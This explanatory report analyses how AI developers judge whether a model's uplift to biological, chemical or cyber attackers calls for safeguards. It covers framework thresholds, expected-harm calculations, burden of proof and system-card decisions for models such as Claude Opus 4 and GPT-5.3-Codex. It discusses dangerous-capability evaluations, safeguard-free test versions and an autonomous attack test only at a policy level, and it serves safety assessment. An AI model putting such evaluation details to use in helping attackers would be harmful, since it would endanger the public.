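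It is safer for an assessor to consider both the cost of prevention and a maximum acceptable harm, and to act at whichever level is lower. Considering only cost would make any amount of harm acceptable when prevention was expensive enough, while considering only the maximum would overlook cheap ways to prevent smaller harms. An assessor who considers one disaster worse than many small losses with the same total can also limit the added chance of a disaster. Small increases accumulate across releases, so the assessor should also compare the total increase since a fixed date with an action level.

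The assessor should set the level at which a change matters before seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives two reasons for stating a risk tolerance explicitly. Outsiders find it hard to scrutinise a tolerance that a company reveals only through its choice of safeguards, and a stated tolerance makes any later weakening visible. All 12 companies in that study scored below 25% on defining their tolerances.

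### The tests in current safety frameworks

Developers differ in how they describe the point at which they will act. The table uses either the latest wording that Anterola, Williams and their colleagues quote or the wording in OpenAI's own framework.

| Developer | Test | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (February 2025) | "Material uplift" beyond public research and existing tools | How much uplift is material |
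| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | How much a single release adds |
| OpenAI, cyber | "Removing existing bottlenecks" to larger operations | Gains that ease a bottleneck without removing it |
| Meta (February 2025) | The attack "would not occur without this particular model" | Attacks that were already possible |
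| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Uplift that causes "additional expected harm at severe scale" | A figure for "severe" |
| Anthropic (April 2026) | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to create and use certain weapons | How much help is significant |

Several of these documents have changed or will change. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April, and Anthropic issued its latest policy in July. The latest version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

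Developers often fail to define the adjective on which their decision depends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises "severe" and "acceptable" for lacking measurable conditions, and "material" has the same problem unless the developer defines it. Williams and colleagues found that companies do not explain how they would decide whether an increase in total risk is "meaningful".

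For their trial, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon defined a "material" gain as one that was statistically significant and at least 10% of an expert rating scale. This makes the result checkable, but the threshold doesn't measure harm.

OpenAI's test for biology and chemistry has the advantage of a fixed baseline, so small increases over several releases still count. It also specifies which people gain capability. But under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model that lowers barriers for experts working on known threats appears to stay in the lowest tier. If a threat model depends on a few skilled people, a developer using this test could miss the main risk.

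The cyber test comes closest to describing a limiting step. OpenAI now also specifies "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which leaves unclear how it would treat uplift to a state or to one person. The word "removing" is also a poor guide to how many attacks a model would add. In the earlier example, the gang's third step could handle only 12 attacks a year. A model that raised this to 24 would double the number of attacks without removing the bottleneck. If another step could handle only 13, removing the bottleneck would add just one attack a year.

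Meta's test identifies cases where withholding one model would stop an attack, which is useful for a release decision. But on a strict reading, a model would pass even if it raised attackers' chance of success in a given year from 1% to 50%, because the attack was already possible without it. A looser reading, which requires only that the attack be unlikely without the model, would cover this case but still miss a rise from 60% to 90%.

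Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to an action level because it refers to added expected harm, but it would need a number to work as one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 revision, welcomes a new set of capability levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment.

Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company wrote in April 2026 that many models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons if the phrase was read literally. It thought this reading didn't match the risks it cared about, and said it would probably revise the wording.

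OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes "High" capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" capability as creating new ones. These levels differ in the kind of change they describe, so the higher level may not always mean more harm. A large increase in an existing crime could add more expected harm than a new attack that almost nobody attempts.

OpenAI's more recent *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared thresholds partly on general ability instead, measured by perplexity (how well a model predicts text). Developers could compare perplexity scores more easily than the results of separate human trials. But misuse assessors could not tell from the scores which attack step had become easier, and would also need the other evaluations that OpenAI recommends.

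### The argument that any uplift is decisive

If someone calls the added risk unacceptable only because the model helps attackers and a successful attack would be catastrophic, they are assuming that any increase in the chance of a catastrophe, however small, is unacceptable.

A small increase in the chance of a catastrophe is not enough on its own to rule out releasing a model. A rule against any such increase would also rule out textbooks and search engines, which help some attackers a little. It could even forbid both releasing and withholding the model, because withholding a model that helps defenders repair software or develop vaccines may also raise the chance of a catastrophe.

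Saying that the model "helps attackers" can also be misleading, because help with one step doesn't increase the number of successful attacks if another step limits that number.

A tiny uplift can matter if the attack would do enough harm. If an attack would kill ten million people, raising its annual chance by one in 100,000 adds 100 expected deaths a year, while raising it by one in a billion adds 0.01. An assessor who acts on increases of 50 or more expected deaths a year should act in the first case but not the second, even though the harm per attack is the same in both.

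A defender of the argument can reply that nobody can tell these two increases apart, which is often true in biology. That uncertainty is a reason to act when a large increase is plausible, but not to act on every increase. If even a pessimistic estimate falls well below the action level, the uncertainty gives no reason to act.

Another reply is that society cannot learn from a catastrophe as it learned from past accidents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that other dangerous industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, and recommends safety margins for AI. This supports setting the action level lower, but not at zero.

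The most practical defence of a simple line is that people find it harder to argue about. For cyber capability, Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, is distinguishable from zero. They argue that this boundary is easier to defend than a specific rate such as 5%, and note that no model from before 2026 had completed the attack.

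To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues count a model as crossing the line only if the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. But a single success always meets this condition, no matter how many runs fail. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of crossing the line in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 100. The result therefore depends largely on the number of runs, which they would fix in advance.

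A threshold like this works better for triggering an inexpensive first response than for deciding whether to release a model. It is intended for roughly that purpose, as a minimum trigger for safeguards and further scrutiny.

### The argument that small uplift is negligible

The argument that a small gain makes no real difference wrongly generalizes from a typical attacker to all attackers. An attacker who gets help with one step often does still need other skills, or could have got the same help elsewhere. But while most would-be attackers may lack the other skills, the added harm comes from those who already have them.

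The argument also leaves out how often people attempt an attack. A 1% increase in the harm from all cyber crime would add about $5 billion a year, even though most attackers would notice little difference.

Anterola and colleagues partly accept the argument for biology, writing that large gains at the information-dependent stages may not substantially raise the chance of success while the physical stages remain very difficult. Doubling the success rate of any stage still doubles the whole attack's chance of success, but a rise from one in a million to two in a million matters only if attempts are very frequent or the harm per success is enormous.

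They also treat this reassurance as temporary, because biological design software and laboratory automation may weaken the physical barriers.

A stronger reply is that skills tend to go together. People who can complete every other step can probably complete this one too, so few attacks succeed only because a model helped. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues somewhat supports this, since a few capable novices seemed to do well at several tasks. But the correlation is unlikely to be perfect. For example, a fraud gang may be good at moving money but bad at persuading victims.

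People who dismiss small gains can also argue that responding to every one would leave safety staff less time for larger risks and restrict legitimate users needlessly. This is a good reason to have an action level, but an assessor still has to estimate the harm from a gain to know whether it falls below that level.

A new model adds little, even at the limiting step, if attackers would otherwise use another tool and would gain nothing from using both. A small uplift is also negligible if the step already succeeds almost every time, or if each attack does little harm and few people attempt one.

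### When a small gain should change the assessment

Five conditions support changing an assessment, and each has a matching reason to leave it alone. The dollar figures come from the invented fraud.

| Reason to change the assessment | Reason to leave it unchanged |
|---|---|
| The gain relieves a limiting step, such as persuasion, which succeeds 5% of the time. | The step already succeeds nearly every time. Raising the choice of victim from 90% to 95% adds only about $170,000 a year. |
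| Nothing available to these attackers supplies the same help. | They already use a cheap tool or service that does. |
| The next limit is well above the current one. | Another step soon stops the increase. |
| Some attackers can do everything else and fail mainly at this step. | Nobody who wants to carry out the attack is in this position. |
| The added harm reaches the action level. | Even a cautious estimate falls below it. |

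The assessor can check for the next limit by following the extra attempts through the remaining steps of the attack. For example, if the fraudsters already try to move as many payments as they can, better persuasion adds almost nothing.

The final condition decides whether the change is large enough to matter. The other four help the assessor estimate the added harm correctly, and they need not all hold completely. If existing tools already supply half the gain, the assessor can count only the other half and compare it with the action level. A model may also add a great deal of harm by making seven moderately difficult steps slightly easier, even if it doesn't relieve any single limiting step.

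An assessor who leaves the assessment unchanged should also record what would reopen it. OpenAI says that when it accepts a risk, it documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for doing so might no longer hold. In the fraud example, one such condition would be the gang finding a new way to launder money.

### Deciding when the estimate is uncertain

The decision is harder when the action level falls within the range of plausible estimates. Suppose a model makes fraudsters 1.4 times as successful at persuasion in a trial, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval comes from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues and is only an illustration here.) The estimated added harm is then $1.2 million a year, with a range from −$0.8 million to $4.9 million, which includes the $2.5 million action level for the safeguard described above.

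To compare the options, the assessor needs to assign probabilities to the gains within this interval. If the possible gains follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average added harm is about $1.4 million a year. This is higher than the central estimate because large gains are further from the centre than large losses. Under the same assumption, there is a 20% chance that the added harm exceeds the action level and a 15% chance that the model reduces harm.

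The table gives the yearly cost of each choice, counting both the safeguard and the added harm that remains. We assume the safeguard removes 80% of the model's effect, whether good or bad.

| Choice | If harm falls by $0.8 million | If harm rises by $1.2 million | If harm rises by $4.9 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | −$0.8 million | $1.2 million | $4.9 million | $1.4 million |
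| Safeguard now | $1.8 million | $2.2 million | $3.0 million | $2.3 million |

Acting now costs about $0.9 million more on average. Averaged over every possible outcome, using a safeguard that turns out not to be worth its cost would lose about $1.1 million a year, while going without one that turns out to be needed would lose about $190,000.

In these figures, a dollar lost by a victim counts the same as a dollar spent by the developer. If the assessor gives the victim's dollar twice as much weight, the action level falls to $1.25 million and acting now becomes the better choice. Acting now is also better if each successful fraud costs $2 million instead of $1 million, because the average added harm rises to $2.8 million. So the same trial result can support opposite decisions, depending on the harm per attack and how the assessor values it.

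Further testing makes sense only if the result could change the decision. A perfect test would let the developer avoid the $190,000 average loss from a missing safeguard, so it is worth at most that much for each year the decision lasts. The added harm would reach the action level if the model raised the success rate of persuasion from 5% to about 9.1%. Detecting that gain with 80% power would take about 600 people in each of two groups, which would cost $240,000 at $200 per person. That is too much for a one-year decision, but it could be worthwhile for a three-year decision, where a perfect test would be worth about $560,000. A real trial would be worth less, since it might not distinguish a gain just below the action level from one just above it.

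**Acting provisionally** means using a cheaper measure while testing continues. Suppose staff could manually review suspicious accounts for three months for $100,000 and prevent 40% of the added harm. On average, the review would prevent about $140,000 in harm, so it is worth doing even though the full safeguard is not. If the decision will last several years, the best of these options is to start the review, run the trial and add the full safeguard if the new estimate exceeds $2.5 million. The developer should set an end date for the review and decide in advance which results would end or replace it, so that it does not become permanent by default.

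The assessor also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. If the developer has to act only if tests prove danger, the assessor uses the low end of the range, −$0.8 million, and the developer does nothing. If the developer has to prove safety, the assessor uses the high end, $4.9 million, and the developer acts.

OpenAI's stated practice is closer to requiring proof of safety. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, and it announced such a judgment in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to GovAI, Anthropic recommends that developers at certain thresholds give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, though it does not commit to this unconditionally.

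Anterola and colleagues propose an intermediate rule for biology. One version would require action if the chance of a successful attack more than doubled in at least 10% of simulated cases, with the gains concentrated at the limiting steps. The fraud result would meet that test, because a tenth of the distribution lies above a 2.1-fold gain. But the rule uses a ratio, so it would treat doubling a trivial risk the same as doubling a grave one. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has the estimates needed to apply the rule.

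The burden of proof affects how well developers test their models. Small trials produce wide ranges of uncertainty, which make danger hard to prove, so a developer that has to act only if danger is proven can benefit from a poor trial. If the developer has to prove safety instead, a larger trial gives it a chance to avoid an unnecessary safeguard.

### Releases that cannot be undone

The developer of a hosted model can keep testing after release and add safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so it has more reason to test before release.

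Suppose publishing the model's weights would benefit users by $2 million a year more than hosting the model, but hosting would prevent 80% of the added harm. The action level is again $2.5 million. At the average estimate of added harm, publishing is better by about $0.9 million a year, so a developer that had to decide immediately and permanently should publish.

But the developer can delay publication while testers run a trial. If people will use the model for five years, a three-month delay gives up about $0.2 million in net benefits on average. Perfect information would be worth about $0.9 million over the remaining time. Even after paying $240,000 for the trial, the developer could do better by waiting if the trial provides enough of that information. The benefit of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, would be smaller if the trial were unlikely to change the decision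 or if an equivalent model were already available to download.

This calculation assumes that publication does not increase the number of attackers or how much the model helps them. Publication may increase both, so a developer should test the modified versions that attackers could make as well as the version it plans to publish.

Hosted releases can also do permanent harm. The developer can close an attacker's account, but the attacker keeps whatever they have learned or built, and no later safeguard can reverse a death. Delaying a release can do permanent harm too, since a hospital that gets a security tool three months late may suffer an attack that the tool would have prevented.

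A developer can reduce both harms by giving the model to selected defenders first, then hosting it more widely, and publishing the weights only later. Misuse during the hosted period would provide evidence about attackers. An absence of misuse would be weaker evidence, because some attackers may avoid a monitored service and wait for a version they can download.

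## How developers have decided in practice

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. The cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show how both companies have judged uplift when making release decisions.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Its policy at the time required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic measured this help against the tools available in 2023. The next level, ASL-4, covered models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

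To test for ASL-3, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, which Anthropic considers the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Tools | Average score | Ratio to control group |
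|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

(This was a different task from the protocol writing described earlier, in which Opus 4 raised scores 1.82 times.)

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still considered the ratio too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3.

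The trial's small size supports that caution. If the margins in the table are standard deviations among nine people per group, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% intervals, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8, so the trial could not show that the true ratio was below the acceptable level.

The upper level is harder to defend. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that five times the control group's 25% would be a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached a ratio of 5 in this trial. A raw uplift of 0.8 would also have been impossible if it means a rise of 80 percentage points. Ho and Berg also criticise Anthropic for not explaining where the levels came from and not publishing the grading rubric.

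Anthropic partly answers the complaint about secrecy in its card. It withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, but shares its complete assessment with outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is probably justified, but doubt that the need for secrecy explains why details as harmless as the range of possible scores are left out.

### Why Anthropic added the safeguards

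The planning trial was one of several tests, which gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and a score above 80% as a sign that a model had reached ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially more risk than before in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Opus 4 beat the human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

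Claude Sonnet 4's trial ratio of 1.70 was also below 2.8, and its virology scores of 55% and 64% fell in the range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic released it with the older, weaker safeguards. Both models were on the acceptable side of the only threshold the trial could test, so that threshold cannot explain why Anthropic treated them differently. The company made an overall judgment that gave weight to Opus 4's clear lead on several tests.

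The policy also required Anthropic to apply the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could also choose a higher standard without being sure that a model needed it.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after its previous release to protect its next leading model this way, even if it had not yet established a need. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they became necessary and to get practice in running them. The trial result therefore gave Anthropic no reason to abandon the plan, but it did not cause the decision.

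The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow class of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to affect few legitimate requests and add only moderate computing costs. A response with small drawbacks is justified at a lower level of risk, so the evidence could support adding these safeguards even if it would not have supported withholding the model.

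Anthropic did not establish that Opus 4 would help a novice produce a weapon. It acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to real attacks than its levels of concern assumed, and that it did not know how uplift in a test translates to the real world. Ho and Berg similarly find no strong evidence that the models of the time could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, partly because the tests left out physical skills and access to laboratories. But they consider Anthropic "largely justified" because the tests also couldn't rule out that possibility.

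The decision confused some readers. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post, asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The safeguards are the same at first, but Anthropic kept the option to remove them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar choice about ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, which was the threshold for High.

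OpenAI's reason was that recent gains might each look minor but could together take a model across the threshold. Its earlier models were already close, and ChatGPT agent was slightly better. A fixed threshold accounts for this accumulation, which a comparison with the previous model can miss.

The gain was small and uneven. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments, but it did better when the main difficulty was finding scattered sources. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature and that OpenAI's o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get at least four right about 5% of the time. SecureBio chose the questions to suit the agent's new abilities, so the difference shows where the agent improved but is weak evidence of how much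 it improved on average.

Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience by reducing days of reading to minutes. They expected inexperienced users to need practical skills and judgment that the model could not supply. Some of its mistakes could have wasted months of a partly trained person's work.

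These findings suggest that people above the level named in the threshold got the greater uplift. OpenAI's threat model included experts creating or modifying biological weapons as well as novices seeking known ones, and OpenAI added safeguards against both before release. A developer can therefore protect against attackers that its formal threshold leaves out, though outsiders can't count on it to do so.

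OpenAI also used its threat model to decide where safeguards should go. It called a step critical if attackers had to complete it, several kinds of attacker commonly faced it, and AI could play a central part in it. The last condition makes sense for placing safeguards, because blocking a model's answers achieves nothing at steps where the model doesn't help. But the resulting list may leave out the limiting step, so an assessor can't use it as a full attack chain.

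OpenAI's response included training the model to refuse, monitoring all of its traffic and banning suspicious accounts. Keren Gu, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had activated the safeguards despite lacking definitive evidence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, praised this in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. *ChatGPT Agent*, a more critical review of the system card, objected that OpenAI had not stated whether it had the security controls that a High rating requires. The card does mention extra controls against theft of the version without safeguards, but the reviewer complained that the standard is too vague for outsiders to check such a claim.

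Controlled trials with people were still rare in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI gave its first precautionary High rating in cyber security to the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The threshold was about removing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, and it did not specify an attacker or a baseline.

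OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company turned this threshold into tests. OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced ways to exploit software, carrying out an attack from beginning to end, and working consistently enough to expand the attack or avoid discovery. It then chose a test for each skill and set a passing score. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

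OpenAI calls passing all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, because the tests are easier than real operations. The hacking challenges test isolated skills, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might interrupt an attack. A model might therefore pass all three and still fail against a real target, though failing any one of them shows that it lacks a needed skill.

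The change from the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, seems to have been small. The two models did equally well on the hacking challenges. OpenAI had judged the older model not consistent enough, but it scored 87% on the consistency test and the new model scored 90%. That is about three more successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts at each). Two equally capable models would differ by that much roughly half the time.

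If the consistency test decided the rating, a difference that could easily be due to chance moved the model into a new category. That would be a poor basis for claiming a sudden jump in danger. It matters less for a precautionary rule, because a model just below a passing score is nearly as worrying as one just above it. A better criticism might be that OpenAI should have acted one model earlier.

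### What a precautionary rating means

A precautionary rating is a decision to act as though the model might have crossed a threshold, because the developer's tests cannot rule this out. It does not mean that the tests found uplift.

Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous capability. A model with the capability always passes their tests, and a model without it passes 30% of the time. If the model fails, they can rule the capability out. If it passes, the chance rises to about 45%. That may be a good reason to add safeguards, but the model is still more likely than not to lack the capability.

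An assessor who treated the rating as proof would overstate the expected harm. If the capability would add $10 million in harm a year, the expected addition is about $4.5 million, so recording it as zero would understate the harm.

Public statements can easily obscure this distinction. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it could not be certain GPT-5.3-Codex had High capability. But according to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Someone who read only the post would reasonably have thought that OpenAI had confirmed the capability.

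Precautionary ratings also tend to last. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent, again without definitive evidence, and by February 2026 it was treating all its recent models that way. In cyber security, GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability. If small increases add up, a newer model will rarely warrant a lower rating than an older one. But a developer that keeps renewing a precautionary rating has less reason to run the trial that would show whether the rating is correct, and defenders outside the company still need to know how large the uplift is.

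### Known and novel weapons in the Claude Mythos 5 card

By 2026, Anthropic's thresholds separated help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the company reported that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons.

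These two judgments are compatible because the higher threshold is about a different kind of help. A team making a known weapon can start from what others have done, and a model can save it time, explain sources and find mistakes. A team making a novel weapon must also design something without precedent, and a model that is good at those other tasks may not be good at design. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, for example, outside experts found that the model could bring together published work on new threats but gave no significant uplift in designing feasible ones beyond existing resources.

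The word "significant" is still hard to apply because the same relative gain can produce very different absolute increases in the chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that making a known weapon takes three steps, and a model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%. The chance of completing all three rises from 12.5% to about 34%. Now suppose that a novel weapon requires the same three steps and a design step that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, with or without the model. The chance of completing all four rises from about 0.013% to 0.034%.

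The team is 2.7 times as likely to succeed in both cases, even though the model doesn't help with the design. Measured as a ratio, the uplift is as significant for novel weapons as for known ones. This may be part of why Anthropic found that many models already met a literal reading of its wording. To judge that a model is below the higher threshold, an assessor has to look at the design step or the absolute chance of success.

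The boundary has also changed. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic described ASL-4 as substantial uplift to state programmes, whether by designing novel weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Significant uplift to well-resourced attackers might have met that description even without help with novel weapons. Anyone comparing a 2025 judgment with a 2026 one therefore needs to read both definitions, because "higher threshold not crossed" may refer to different thresholds.

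A developer's assessment of a new model can rely on its assessment of an earlier one. Anthropic begins the summary of safety evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 by noting that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. But such a model could still be better at the one step that limits an attacker.

### GPT-6 Astra and the human attacker

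In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber security, the level above High. Under the definition in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

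Under that definition, the rating depends on what the model does alone. Anterola and colleagues classify both of OpenAI's cyber levels as based on capability, with no comparison case. A trial comparing people with and without the model would not show whether the model meets the definition.

In AISI's later test on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra carried out a long attack by itself, which supports part of the rating. The network had no defenders, so the test is weaker evidence that the model could succeed against "hardened" targets in the real world.

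If a model can do the technical work alone, an assessment built around human attackers has to change. Suppose that 1,000 novices attempt an attack each year and 0.1% succeed, while 20 experts attempt it and 20% succeed. That gives about five successes a year, four of them by experts. Now suppose that a model completes the attack 30% of the time, whoever gives it the instruction. If everyone can use it, there will be about 306 successes, 300 of them by novices. (All of these figures are invented.)

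Access to the model now matters instead of the attackers' skill, which previously separated the two groups. If safeguards and vetting kept out 99% of both groups, there would be about eight successes. Getting access has become a step in the attack, so the assessor needs to give it a probability, like any other step.

Someone still has to want the attack, choose a target and pay for the computing. A criminal also has to turn a technical success into money, which the definition of Critical leaves out. Human attackers therefore do much to determine how many attacks are attempted and how much harm each success causes, even if they contribute little to the technical steps. The model's own success rate becomes the better measure of those steps, and a trial with novices could understate the risk if they interfere with a model that would do better alone.

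### Comparing the decisions

| Model | Attacker in the test or threshold | Comparison case | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | People with basic technical training | Tools of 2023; internet only in the trial | Could not rule out the threshold |
| ChatGPT agent | Novices, with experts added in the threat model | Mainly earlier models and human experts | Could not rule out the threshold |
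| GPT-5.3-Codex | None named | None | Could not rule out the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Well-resourced attackers | A world with the best AI models of 2023 | Significant uplift, but below the threshold for novel weapons |
| GPT-6 Astra | None needed | None | Critical |

The labels are not comparable across these cases. OpenAI's High level refers to novices in biology but to the scale of operations in cyber security. Anterola and colleagues note that a model's cyber capabilities could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on added harm. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold, so the company kept testing for cyber capability without a commitment that any result would trigger safeguards.

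None of the three precautionary decisions came with a published estimate of expected harm. Anthropic mentioned a probabilistic model for translating test results into real uplift, but its card includes no harm figure from that model. The lack of an estimate is tolerable when a developer is adding safeguards that are only a fairly small burden. It would be much harder to accept in a decision to publish a model's weights, or to remove safeguards because a model had turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

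The companies used their discretion cautiously in these three cases. Anthropic added safeguards even though the result was within the level it had set as acceptable, and OpenAI added them while admitting that it lacked proof. But their rules would also have allowed less cautious choices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes this criticism of the whole industry. It scored 12 companies' frameworks against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The study found commitments so vague that outsiders could not easily predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

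Ho and Berg add that developers have a commercial incentive to test too little or to report less than they find, and they suggest trusting tests by outside organisations more. Fixing criteria in advance, as in Amazon's trial, would also help. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon used the trial's results when deciding on safeguards and deployment.
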